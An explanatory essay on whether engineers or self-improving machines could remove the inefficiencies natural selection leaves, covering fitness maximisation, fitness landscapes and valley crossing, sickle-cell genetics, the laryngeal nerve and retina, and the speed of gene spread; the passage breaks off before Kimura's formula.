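# Whether designed or self-improving optimisers can remove the inefficiencies that natural selection leaves

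## What is being claimed, and what counts as an inefficiency?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more or less common in a population according to how well the organisms that carry them reproduce. It has produced eyes, wings and brains without a designer, but also bodies and habits that look badly made, and biologists since Darwin have remarked on the waste. Some recent writers claim that an engineer, or a machine able to redesign itself, could remove the faults that selection leaves. Whether they are right depends on how selection works, how good its products already are, and what a critic means by "better".

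### Selection as an optimiser

Natural selection requires individuals to differ, offspring to inherit their parents' traits through genes, and some variants to leave more offspring than others in the conditions of the time. The genes of those variants then make up a larger share of the next generation. Individuals differ partly because mutations (copying errors in genes) keep supplying new variants. Selection can be fast enough to observe. A textbook chapter by Bergstrom reports that a drought shortened the flowering times of plants between 1997 and 2004.

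Biologists use *fitness* to mean the expected reproductive success of a genotype or trait, relative to its rivals in a given environment. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism happened to leave, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* therefore stresses that the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what the term means. The environment is part of the definition because a genotype that does well in a drought may do badly in a wet year.

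An optimiser, in the broad sense, is any process that searches among possible designs and tends to keep those that score higher on some measure. Natural selection is an optimiser in this sense, with mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction supplying the candidates and reproductive success serving as the score. An engineer comparing prototypes is one too, but the engineer can also choose a change for its predicted consequences, accepting a loss now for a gain later. Selection cannot do this, as Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) point out in *Sex and Death*. A mutation that lowers fitness today tends to disappear, even if later mutations could have built on it.

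### The claim and its forerunners

The claim took its present form in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a conference talk by Omohundro (2007). Omohundro described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month and gaining no offspring by it. If the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, Omohundro argued, males that ignored them would have outreproduced males that attacked them. Evolution therefore pushes creatures towards rationality "only in the situations that actually occur". Omohundro argued that a self-improving system, meaning one that changes its own code, parameters or design to perform better, would consider all possibilities in advance and have an incentive to remove any weakness it found. Omohundro also argued that such systems converge on the ideal rational agent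 of economics.

He was speaking of machines that nobody had built, and no finite machine can examine "all possibilities". A weaker contrast still holds. A system with a model of its own workings can look for faults that no past event has exposed, whereas selection can act on a fault only after it has reduced some organism's survival or reproduction.

In a series of essays published in November 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, compared natural selection with a human engineer. *An Alien God* argued that an engineer can redesign several parts of a system at once and plan for future changes, while selection must proceed through single mutations that each leave a living organism. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* calculated how slowly a beneficial gene spreads and contrasted this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts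 in an afternoon. In the same essay, Yudkowsky conceded that biology still beats human technology in some ways; for example, nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

The two versions of the claim need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. Yudkowsky's version is about designed optimisers, meaning people, teams or programs that improve a system towards a goal chosen in advance. Engineering offers a long record of such work to inspect. Omohundro's version is about systems that improve themselves, for which the record is short.

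The complaint that nature works badly is much older than either. In a letter of July 1856, *To J. D. Hooker*, Darwin discussed fertilisation in plants and sea creatures, especially the extravagance of pollen, and remarked that a Devil's chaplain could write a book on nature's "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low & horridly cruel" works. He gave more examples in *On the Origin of Species*, including the bee killed by its own sting, the drones produced in vast numbers for a single act, and the pollen wasted by fir trees. *Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) quotes the passage at length. Darwin wrote that, given the theory of natural selection, it was surprising that naturalists had not found more such cases.

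Jacob, a French geneticist, gave this complaint its best-known image when he compared selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works to a plan, with materials and tools prepared for the job, and a good one comes close to the perfection that the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer has no plan and makes something workable from whatever is available. In Jacob's examples, selection made lungs from a piece of oesophagus and part of the ear from a piece of jaw. He also cited an estimate that half of all human conceptions end in spontaneous abortion, many because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes, even though selection has had many millions of years to refine the reproductive mechanism. The image can be used without the criticism. According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, a history of the metaphor, Darwin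 had used it to describe how evolution proceeds, and Jacob tied it to imperfection.

In *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins turned the scattered examples into a list of reasons why selection should fall short of the best design. He proposed calling selection "meliorizing", from the Latin for "better", because it picks the better of the alternatives that happen to be present, which seldom include the best conceivable design.

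### The opposite presumption

When a trait seems to have no function, many biologists suspect that it has one the observer has missed. Their slogan is "Evolution is cleverer than you are" (Salk Institute, 2007). Francis Crick jokingly credited it to his colleague, the chemist Leslie Orgel, as Orgel's Second Rule, and people now use it to answer arguments from ignorance. The geneticist Richard Lewontin took a similar view in 1967, writing that all evolutionists agreed it was virtually impossible to do a better job than an organism does in its own environment. He later changed his mind, and Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked what they called a faith in selection as an optimising agent, arguing that its adherents split an organism into separate traits and made up an adaptive story for each.

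The presumption still has a respectable record. Dawkins, who did not believe that selection makes organisms perfect, collected several of its successes. Biologists had confidently asserted that it could not matter to a snail whether its shell had one band or two, but fieldwork then found that selection maintained the difference. A supposed ornament on a small millipede turned out to be central to how the animal lives. Karl von Frisch refused to believe that flowers were coloured for nothing, which led him to show that honeybees see colour. As Dawkins says, these cases do not prove the presumption, since each trait needs its own test. They do show that failing to see a use for a trait is weak evidence that it has none. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg later applied the presumption to proposals for improving the human body, asking why, if a change is so good, it has not already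 evolved.

### Three yardsticks

People disagree about this partly because they are measuring different things. An inefficiency is a shortfall from a design that would be better by a stated measure and possible under stated constraints. A claim of waste is hard to assess if it leaves out the measure or the constraints. Dawkins imagines asking an engineer to design the ideal bird's wing. The engineer would want to know whether titanium is allowed and how much of the bird's resources can be diverted from producing eggs.

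Critics of evolved traits use at least three measures of inefficiency. They may ask whether another version of the trait would leave more descendants, which is the only measure that selection responds to. They may compare the trait with a physical limit, such as the least energy any device would need to do the same job. Or they may ask whether the trait serves what a designer wants, which might be health, long life, a heavier crop or the absence of pain.

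Human fat storage rates differently on each measure. Yudkowsky assumes that calories were reliably scarce in the environment of human ancestors, so genes for loving calories spread. Biologists still argue about how far famine shaped human fat, but on his premise a body that craved rich food and stored the surplus did well by the measure of reproductive success. It is less clear how the same body does by that measure in a city full of cheap food, because much of the harm from obesity comes after people have had their children. On the physical measure, fat is an excellent store, with more than twice the energy of starch per gram and roughly four-fifths that of petrol, which leaves little room for a better material. A designer who wanted people to live long and healthy lives would still object to the system as a whole. Yudkowsky's imaginary engineer gives people taste buds that track what the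 body needs, so that cheeseburgers are delicious when the body is short of fat and lettuce is delicious when it is not.

The designer's measure also includes inefficiencies that selection would never correct, however long it ran. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. A painless death would not reduce the elephant's reproductive success, as Yudkowsky observes, but it would not increase it either, since the animal has finished breeding. The starvation is therefore not an inefficiency when measured by reproductive success.

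Some traits seem inefficient even when measured by reproductive success. Gannets normally lay one egg, but when the ornithologist Bryan Nelson gave them a second, they incubated and reared both chicks. David Lack suggested that the single egg dated from a time when food was scarcer, which Dawkins thought plausible and testable. Rearing two chicks in one season does not prove that laying one egg is inefficient, because the extra work may reduce the parents' later broods. The example still has the right form, because it includes a stated measure and an alternative that somebody has tried.

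### Does selection maximise fitness?

If natural selection always maximised fitness, it would leave few inefficiencies by the measure of reproductive success. Behavioural ecologists often write as if it did, and population geneticists mostly deny it. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguished four propositions and found that the two camps were often discussing different ones. The propositions differ in what is maximised, either the population's average fitness or the fitness each individual gets from its own strategy, and in whether they describe where a population comes to rest or the direction in which it moves. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, argued that none of the four entails any other.

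The sickle-cell gene shows how selection can maximise a population's average fitness and still leave a predictable share of individuals badly off. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. In the simplest model of such a gene, selection brings the population to the gene frequency with the highest average fitness that random mating allows. Yet when two carriers have children, on average half the children inherit either no copy or two, and both combinations are less fit than a single copy where malaria is common.

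In other cases the average itself goes down. Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, notes that selection leads to adaptation only under very restricted conditions, and that the most notable exception is frequency dependence, where the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is. A small invented example shows how the fitness of a whole population can fall when the traits of some affect the fortunes of all. Suppose that some individuals, the givers, pay a cost to produce a benefit which everyone shares, while the takers pay nothing. Let *p* be the fraction of givers, and count fitness in offspring per parent:

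- a giver has 0.9 + 0.5*p* offspring;
- a taker has 1 + 0.5*p* offspring;
- the average is 1 + 0.4*p*.

A taker always has 0.1 more offspring than a giver, so takers spread. As they do, the average number of offspring falls from 1.4 in a population of givers towards 1 in a population of takers. Selection has worked without interruption, yet everyone has fewer offspring than before.

This seems to conflict with R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, but the two are compatible because the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. It equates the increase in average fitness due to selection with the heritable variance in fitness, which cannot be negative. On the newer interpretation that Birch examines, the theorem is exactly true under minimal assumptions, but it counts only the effect of changing gene frequencies while each type's fitness stays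 fixed. In the example where half the population are givers, givers have 1.15 offspring and takers 1.25, so the average is 1.2. One generation later, givers make up 47.9 per cent of the population. At the old fitness values the average would now be about 1.202, and Fisher's theorem covers only that small rise. The actual average is about 1.192, because fewer givers produce less for everyone to share.

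Okasha, a philosopher of biology, therefore argues that Fisher's fundamental theorem shows selection to be optimising only in a weak sense. In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, he also argues that a population climbs a hill of fitness only under particular conditions, and even then does not usually take the steepest route, so it is misleading to liken selection to a goal-directed choice.

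The most ambitious defence of maximisation comes from the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen. In his Formal Darwinism project, he tries to prove links between the equations for gene frequencies and the mathematics of an individual choosing its best strategy, and so to justify the way behavioural ecologists already work. Birch concludes that neither these links nor Fisher's theorem establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. The same approach seems right for the argument about waste, because theory alone does not guarantee either that an evolved trait is the best available or that it can be improved. Selection is still an optimiser in the broad sense, since it tends to keep what scores higher at the time.

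### Where apparent waste comes from

*Richard Dawkins on Constraints on Natural Selection* (Al-Shawaf and Zreik, 2020) gives the six constraints on Dawkins's list: time lags, historical constraints, trade-offs, lack of genetic variation, selection at different levels and unpredictable environments. It is easier to see what a designer could remove if we regroup these and add one that the list omits, the weakness of selection itself.

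Some waste remains because natural selection gets stuck on a design that any small change would make worse, even though a large change would improve it. Mutations that might have led to a different design came too late or never occurred. Dawkins illustrates this by asking what the first jet engine would have looked like if its builders had had to evolve it from a propeller engine, one screw at a time, with each intermediate version flying better than the last.

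Selection can also be too weak or too slow to remove an inefficiency. Chance differences in who reproduces can outweigh a very slight improvement, and even a useful gene needs many generations to spread.

Environments change faster than genes do. Rolling into a ball protects a hedgehog from predators but not from cars. Omohundro's bird is another example, as is much of the human appetite for sugar and fat.

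Conflict between rivals produces another kind of waste. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody designs a toaster with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away, yet foxes and rabbits work against each other in the same way. Conflict also causes waste within a species. In harem-forming mammals, a few males father all the young while the rest eat almost half the population's food. Even so, Dawkins points out, no mutant that changed the ratio of sons to daughters could do better. A designer could end such a contest only if it were in charge of both sides.

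Finally, there are trade-offs, in which improving one property necessarily worsens another, so what looks like waste may not be. Dawkins and Jane Brockmann thought for a time that digger wasps were making a plain error. Two females sometimes stock the same burrow with paralysed katydids and then fight over it. Each seemed to fight for as long as her own contribution warranted, even though the winner would get the whole store. People make the same mistake when they keep funding a failing project because of what they have already spent. But the wasps apparently cannot count what is in a burrow, and for an animal that knows only what it has put in, the behaviour is close to the best available. A related wasp, which tends several burrows at once, can assess their contents, but it inspects each one in the morning and ignores the contents for the rest of the day, as if inspection were demanding.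 For the wasp with a single burrow, which only occasionally meets a rival, the ability to count may well use more resources than it would save.

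## Why does selection without foresight get stuck on poor designs?

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement over hilly ground, with height representing fitness. He worried that a population would climb whichever hill it was on and then be unable to reach a higher one. For decades this was mainly a metaphor. Biologists can now measure small parts of this landscape, and their results support his worry in some places but not in others.

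### Landscapes, paths and peaks

A fitness landscape is a map that assigns a fitness to every genotype, with genotypes one mutation apart counted as neighbours. The landscape for a stretch of just nine DNA letters contains 4⁹, or 262,144, genotypes, because each letter can be any of four. Each genotype has 27 neighbours, since each of its nine letters can change into three others.

Theorists usually start with a simple model in which mutations are rare and selection is strong. The whole population shares one genotype until a fitter one, a single mutation away, appears and takes over. This repeats until the population reaches a local optimum, a genotype that no single mutation improves. A fitter genotype two mutations away makes no difference, because selection acts only on variants that exist.

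Whether a population can get from one genotype to a better one depends on the genotypes in between. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) calls a path accessible if fitness rises at every step. Two genotypes that differ by five mutations have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 direct paths between them, one for each order in which the mutations can occur. If each mutation helps regardless of which others are present, all 120 paths are accessible.

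Often, though, a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genotype, which biologists call epistasis. The form that closes paths is sign epistasis, in which a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another. Suppose that genotype *ab* has a fitness of 1, that changing either *a* to *A* or *b* to *B* lowers fitness to 0.99, and that the double mutant *AB* has a fitness of 1.05. If these are the only mutations possible, a population at *ab* is stuck. If instead *A* alone raises fitness to 1.02, while *B* alone still lowers it, the population can reach *AB* by acquiring *A* first. In that case, sign epistasis has closed one path and left the other open.

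In the version where the population is stuck, each mutation determines whether the other helps or harms. Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that, if no mutation is neutral, a landscape with more than one peak must contain at least one such pair. A landscape that contains such a pair may still have only one peak, because a third mutation may offer a way round. Srivastava and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that a landscape can have a single peak even when almost every pair of mutations blocks both direct routes. A few such pairs are therefore poor evidence that a population will get stuck.

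### Five mutations in a resistance gene

The best-known measurement concerns a bacterial gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in this gene together raise resistance to one of those drugs, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put them into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and measured how much cefotaxime each strain could withstand. The five mutations can be added one at a time in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Mutations with larger effects are probably more likely to take over a population, and if so, about half of all evolving populations would follow just two of those 18 orders.

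The chemistry of the enzyme explains much of this. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime, but also less stable and more likely to clump. Another mutation, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable and slightly slower. M182T brought no detectable gain in resistance on the original gene, but raised resistance about 23-fold once G238S was present. Weinreich and colleagues could compare strains with and without M182T in 16 genetic backgrounds. It helped in eight, harmed in three and made no clear difference in the other five. An engineer who understood the enzyme might install M182T first to prepare for G238S, but selection for resistance would not favour that order, because M182T brings no immediate gain.

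Sign epistasis closed most of the routes to the best genotype in this experiment, but a population could still reach it from any starting point. Every other genotype had at least one neighbour with higher resistance, so the landscape had a single peak and selection could not get stuck on a poorer design.

The count of 18 also depends on the model's assumptions. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, found that more paths become available if mutations with no effect on resistance can also spread. The environment matters too. *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance*, a review of research on β-lactamases, reports that a related enzyme could reach its highest resistance only when two antibiotics were present together.

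Other enzymes do get stuck on poor designs. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* describes simulations of the malaria parasite evolving resistance to a drug through changes in one enzyme, dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR). In 93 per cent of runs, the parasite ended at one of two genotypes with very high resistance. In the other 7 per cent, it stopped at a double mutant that ranked fifth.

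*Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* reports a similar barrier in a laboratory experiment. The researchers tried to restore an enzyme's former activity through repeated rounds of mutation and selection, discarding every variant that reversed an earlier mutation. Activity rose 70-fold in five rounds, then levelled off below its original value. The researchers noted that they had always continued from the best variant of each round, and so might have missed a path through neutral or less improved variants.

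### How long it takes to cross a valley

Given enough time, a population on a low peak can reach a higher one by crossing the fitness valley between them, which consists of less fit genotypes. For example, in an asexual population of one million, two particular mutations might each arise at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per individual per generation. Either mutation alone reduces fitness by 1 per cent, but the two together increase it by 5 per cent.

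In a population of this size, the harmful single mutants almost never take over. The likely way across is for a single mutant's descendants to survive in small numbers until one of them acquires the other mutation, a process known as stochastic tunnelling. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derived the expected wait:

wait in generations ≈ *δ* / (*N* × *μ*₀ × *μ*₁ × *s*)

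Here *δ* is the cost of a single mutation, *N* is the population size, *s* is the gain from the pair, and *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the rates of the first and second mutations. Because either mutation can come first, *μ*₀ is 2 × 10⁻⁸. The reasoning behind the formula is easier to follow with the numbers filled in:

- Single mutants appear at a rate of 1,000,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.02 per generation, or one every 50 generations.
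- With a handicap of 1 per cent, the line descended from a single mutant amounts on average to about 100 individuals, added up over all its generations, before it dies out.
- Each of those individuals has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a double mutant, and a new double mutant has roughly a 5 per cent chance of surviving the accidents of its first generations.
- A line therefore succeeds with a probability of 100 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.05, or one in 20 million.

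If an attempt occurs once every 50 generations and one in 20 million succeeds, the expected wait is about a billion generations. At one generation a year, that is longer than animals have existed.

This example meets the conditions for the formula to hold. New single mutants must appear much less than once per generation, and here they appear 0.02 times. Their fitness disadvantage must be much larger than 2√(*μ*₁*s*), about 0.00004 here, or selection against them would hardly matter. The population must also be large enough (above roughly 1,200 here) that a harmful mutation is unlikely to take over by chance before a double mutant succeeds.

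The expected wait depends heavily on the mutations' fitness effects and on population size. If each mutation alone is neutral, the wait falls to about 2.2 million generations. If the first mutation alone raised fitness by 5 per cent, it would appear and take hold in about a thousand generations. A billion bacteria would need about a million generations to cross the original valley, which at ten generations a day is less than 300 years. Weissman and colleagues conclude that large populations may cross valleys quite often when the intermediate genotypes are close to neutral. Long waits occur mainly in small populations and for changes whose intermediate stages substantially reduce fitness.

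Sex can bring two mutations together, but it can also separate them. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little genetic reshuffling between the two sites can shorten the wait for a population to acquire both mutations by up to several orders of magnitude. Frequent reshuffling lengthens the wait. If the population is large and single mutants also suffer substantially, the wait then grows exponentially with population size, and for practical purposes the population never acquires the pair.

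An engineer can avoid the wait by making both changes in one edit, so that no organism carries one change alone and is harmed by it. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) call cases like this "evolutionary incapacity" in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. People can start from a goal and work backwards, using tools and materials that evolution never had, so even a mediocre engineer can sometimes do what evolution could not.

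The engineer still has to know which two changes to make. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single mutations and about 4.5 million possible pairs. Being able to make two changes at once is not much help without a theory of how the protein works or a way to test millions of variants. Bostrom and colleagues themselves advise caution in arguing that evolution was incapable of finding an improvement, since it has often achieved with primitive means what people cannot do with the latest technology.

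### How often do real landscapes trap a population?

The wait matters only if populations often end up on low peaks. Two large experiments suggest that, within a short stretch of DNA, this may happen less often than Wright feared.

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, García Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reported the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of the *E. coli* enzyme DHFR. The researchers grew the bacteria in trimethoprim, an antibiotic that attacks this enzyme. Many paths of steadily increasing fitness led to the highest peaks, even though the landscape had 514 peaks in all and a population can get stuck on a low one.

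*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024) measured how strongly a bacterial protein, TetR, repressed a gene for each of 17,765 versions of the short DNA sequence it binds to. This landscape was also very rugged, and most of its high peaks were accessible. Even so, only about a fifth of the simulated populations reached one.

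Many peaks can coexist with many open paths partly because a population can move in so many directions. A nine-letter stretch of DNA has 27 neighbours, and a population is stuck only if all of them are worse. If every genotype had a fitness drawn at random, only one genotype in 28 would be a peak. Srivastava and colleagues also give a formula for the average height of those peaks, which would be 28/29, or about 0.97, if the fitness values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A population stuck on such a peak would have little left to gain. With other distributions, the average peak can be much further below the best.

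The same review warns against reading too much into the size of a peak's basin, meaning the set of genotypes from which some rising path leads to that peak. The high peaks in the DHFR landscape share one very large basin, but large basins are common even when fitness values are random. In a random landscape for a long stretch of DNA, an average peak can be reached from about 53 per cent of all genotypes. Because the basins overlap, a single genotype may have paths to many peaks, good and bad, and which one the population climbs depends on chance. Basin size may therefore be a poor guide to where a population will end up.

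Ruggedness, or how many peaks a fitness landscape has, is also a poor guide on its own to whether selection will get stuck. Srivastava and colleagues compare two well-studied theoretical landscapes. In one, each gene interacts with only a few others, so there are relatively few peaks, yet accessible paths across long distances disappear as the number of genes grows. In the other, fitness generally rises towards one genotype, with random variation added, and even a slight slope makes that genotype accessible with high probability. Even an accessible path may be too long for a population to complete.

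They propose measuring the outcome directly. They would multiply the probability that an evolving population ends on each peak by that peak's fitness relative to the highest peak, add up the results and subtract the total from 1. If 70 per cent of populations reach the best peak and 30 per cent stop at one that is 60 per cent as fit, the answer is 1 − (0.7 + 0.18) = 0.12. This is the average shortfall in fitness that selection leaves on that landscape, and anyone arguing about how wasteful evolution is needs to know it. Biologists have mapped few landscapes in enough detail to calculate it, and they do not know how typical those few are. Changes in the environment can also shift the peaks, which sometimes frees a population that was stuck on one genotype.

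### Two anatomical cases

The textbook examples of bad design are organs rather than stretches of DNA. Nobody can list a giraffe's neighbouring genotypes and measure their fitness, so the evidence has to come from anatomy and embryology.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx, branches from the vagus nerve, which runs down from the brain. On the left side, the branch leaves the vagus in the chest, loops under the aorta (the great artery from the heart) and climbs back up the neck. In an adult giraffe, this detour adds more than four metres. The corresponding nerve in a fish runs almost directly to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries that supply them. As the ancestors of land vertebrates evolved necks and their hearts moved further back, the nerve stayed trapped below the artery, and the loop lengthened in small steps.

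The detour probably does less harm than its length suggests. A fast nerve fibre carries signals at roughly 50 metres a second, so four extra metres delay a signal by less than a tenth of a second. The animal must also grow and maintain the extra fibre, and in people the long route exposes the nerve to damage from tumours and swollen arteries in the chest. The route is of some use, because the nerve supplies the windpipe and gullet on its way up, but shorter branches could do the same.

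A rare human variant shows that a direct route is possible. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right laryngeal nerve runs straight to the larynx, and these people usually speak normally. The variant occurs when the artery that normally holds the right nerve down develops abnormally. The replacement artery usually passes behind the gullet, where it sometimes makes swallowing difficult. The same change that straightens the nerve thus introduces a new fault, as one would expect if the usual course were a local optimum. This isn't proof, since nobody has shown that every small change to the nerve's course lowers fitness. But no one has identified an advantage of the loop that would give an engineer a reason to copy it.

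The vertebrate retina is a weaker example. Its light-detecting cells lie behind the nerve cells that process their signals, so light has to pass through other tissue to reach them. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes the blind spot. Octopuses and squid have their detectors at the front and no blind spot. The difference arises in the embryo, where the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain from a sheet of tissue that folds so that the detectors face away from the light. Turning the retina round would require many coordinated changes, and an eye with its retina half turned would presumably see badly.

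Still, the vertebrate arrangement has benefits. It places the detectors close to a rich blood supply and against a layer of pigmented cells that renews their light-sensitive chemicals and digests their worn-out parts. Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that Müller cells, the long supporting cells that span the retina, guide light through the nerve tissue with little scattering. Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is Our Retina Really Upside Down?*, point out that the arrangement also saves space. An eye needs a gap between its lens and its detectors to focus, and in vertebrates the processing cells occupy part of that gap. In an octopus-type eye, any such cells have to go behind the detectors. The saving matters most in very small eyes, such as those of fish larvae.

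Some of these benefits are stronger evidence against bad design than others. The light guides solve a problem that an octopus does not have, so they show that selection has made the layout work well, but not that the layout was a good choice. Saving space is a real advantage over the octopus's arrangement, but human eyes have more room, so a designer might still turn their retina round. The designer would then need another way to nourish and renew the detectors. The retina is good evidence that a layout can become fixed early and stay fixed, but it remains an open question whether this layout is inefficient.

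### When inheritance blocks the best design

In sexual species, the best combination of genes may already exist but be unable to spread through the whole population, because reproduction breaks it up every generation. The sickle-cell gene shows how much fitness a population can lose this way.

Suppose that, compared with people who have one copy of the sickle-cell allele (the version of the gene that causes sickling), people with no copies lose 10 per cent of fitness to malaria and people with two lose 80 per cent to anaemia. While the allele is rare, almost everyone who carries it has only one copy, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two copies, and it stops spreading when its frequency reaches 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent.

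At that frequency, if people mate at random, about 79 per cent have no copy of the allele, 20 per cent have one and just over 1 per cent have two. Average fitness is about 9 per cent lower than it would be if everyone had one copy. Nearly nine-tenths of this loss falls on people with no copy, who lack protection from malaria, and the rest on people with two, who have severe anaemia. Selection cannot reduce the loss by making the allele more or less common.

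A mutation that put both versions of the gene side by side on one chromosome might do better, because every child could then inherit the useful combination intact. Some mosquitoes have such a duplication, which pairs an insecticide-resistant version of a gene with the ordinary one.

Another human allele, haemoglobin C, also protects against malaria. Modiano and colleagues reported in 2001 that in Burkina Faso one copy of C reduced the risk of clinical malaria by 29 per cent and two copies by 93 per cent, and two copies usually cause only mild anaemia. But while C is rare, hardly anyone has two copies, so most carriers get only the smaller benefit. Where the sickle-cell allele is already common, some carriers of C also inherit that allele, and the combination causes another sickling disease. The sickle-cell allele therefore makes it harder for C, the better remedy, to spread. Someone able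 to change a whole population's genes at once could skip the stage at which C is rare.

### Can evolvability stand in for foresight?

Lineages differ in evolvability, their capacity to produce useful heritable variation, and selection may favour the more evolvable ones. If so, a lineage could come to produce the variants it will later need, even though nothing in the process predicts the future.

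Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, defend this possibility by comparing evolution with learning. A learning system has no access to the future either, but if it picks up the regularities behind past examples, it can also do well on new ones. They argue that selection can similarly change how genes interact during development, so that past environments can influence which variants later mutations produce.

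Suppose an animal's ancestors did best with longer legs in some periods and shorter legs in others, but always with front and hind legs that matched. Selection might favour gene interactions that let one mutation lengthen all four legs. The lineage could then reach a new leg length in one step, without passing through a less fit stage with mismatched legs. The argument rests largely on mathematical parallels and simulations, and it holds only to the extent that the new environment shares structure with the old ones.

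Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental Evolution of Evolvability*, produced something similar in bacteria. They required lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between making cellulose and not making it. A lineage that failed to switch in time died out, and descendants of a successful lineage took its place. At first the bacteria switched through mutations in a variety of genes. Eventually one lineage evolved a site that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, and mutations there could turn cellulose production on and off.

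The result shows that selection among lineages can concentrate mutations where they have been useful. But the experimenters kept alternating the same two demands, and made whole lineages survive or die by how quickly they responded. A highly mutable cellulose switch would not help with a different kind of demand. Conditions like those in the experiment do exist in nature, and some disease-causing bacteria have similar switches, probably because they repeatedly face the same changes inside their hosts.

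Evolvability therefore works more like memory than like foresight. An engineer with a good enough model can prepare for something that has never happened, such as the first flight of a new kind of aircraft. A lineage can be prepared for a new problem only by luck or to the extent that the problem resembles old ones. In the valley calculated above, an evolvable lineage would have an advantage if its ancestors had often needed similar pairs of mutations, but would otherwise face the same billion-generation wait.

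## Which inefficiencies are too slight or too recent for selection to remove?

Even when there is no fitness valley to cross, selection can be too slow or too weak to make an improvement. Population geneticists can calculate both limits.

### How fast a useful gene spreads

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky criticises evolution partly for how often it loses small improvements and how slowly it spreads the rest. A mutation that gives its bearers 3 per cent more children than everyone else will probably disappear early, because its first few bearers may happen to leave no children. A new mutation with a small advantage *s* survives this early stage with a probability of about 2*s*, which here is 6 per cent. If it survives, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*, or about 768 generations in a population of 100,000.

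The formula comes from the ratio of bearers to non-bearers, which grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* every generation. That ratio has to rise from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*², which takes ln(*N*²)/*s* generations. Population size matters little because the time depends only on its logarithm (with *s* = 0.03, a population of 500,000 needs 875 generations), but halving the advantage doubles the time.

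For a new mutation, 768 generations is too low because it leaves out the wait for the mutation to occur. Yudkowsky assumes 10⁻⁸ copying errors per DNA letter per generation. At that rate, a particular mutation would arise about once every thousand generations in a population of 100,000, counting one gene copy per individual. Only 6 per cent of these mutations survive, so the expected wait for a successful one is about 17,000 generations. Mechanisms with interdependent parts take even longer. If gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage only alongside gene A, and 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent.

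Real populations can often avoid much of this delay because many useful variants are already present when conditions change. A variant that makes up 1 per cent of the gene copies in a large population is unlikely to vanish by chance, and with a 3 per cent advantage it reaches 99 per cent in about 300 generations. Sexual reproduction also lets useful variants of different genes spread at the same time and come together in the same individuals, so a hundred improvements need not take a hundred times as long as one. Where many genes affect a trait, small changes in the frequency of each can shift the trait noticeably within a few generations. This is presumably how plants came to flower earlier after only seven years of changed conditions. Yudkowsky's calculation fits best when a new mechanism needs several new mutations, each useless without the one before. Even then, a later mutation can start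 to spread once the one it depends on is common, before every individual has it.

Some inefficiencies may be too recent for selection to have removed. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, or about 480 human generations at 25 years each. By the same arithmetic, a variant that made up 1 per cent of gene copies then would make up about 55 per cent now if it had a constant advantage of 1 per cent, but only 1.6 per cent if the advantage were 0.1 per cent. Cheap, plentiful food has been common in rich countries for perhaps three generations, in which even the variant with the larger advantage would have gone from 1 per cent to only 1.03 per cent. Appetites that suited older conditions could therefore persist for thousands of years, whereas a designer who knew what had changed could respond at once.

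### The drift barrier

Chance affects more than a mutation's first few generations. Genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies caused by chance in who reproduces, continues throughout, and the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how it combines with selection. In an idealised population of *N* individuals, each with two copies of every gene, suppose that one copy of a new mutation changes fitness by *s* and two copies change it by twice as much. The probability that the mutation eventually takes over is:

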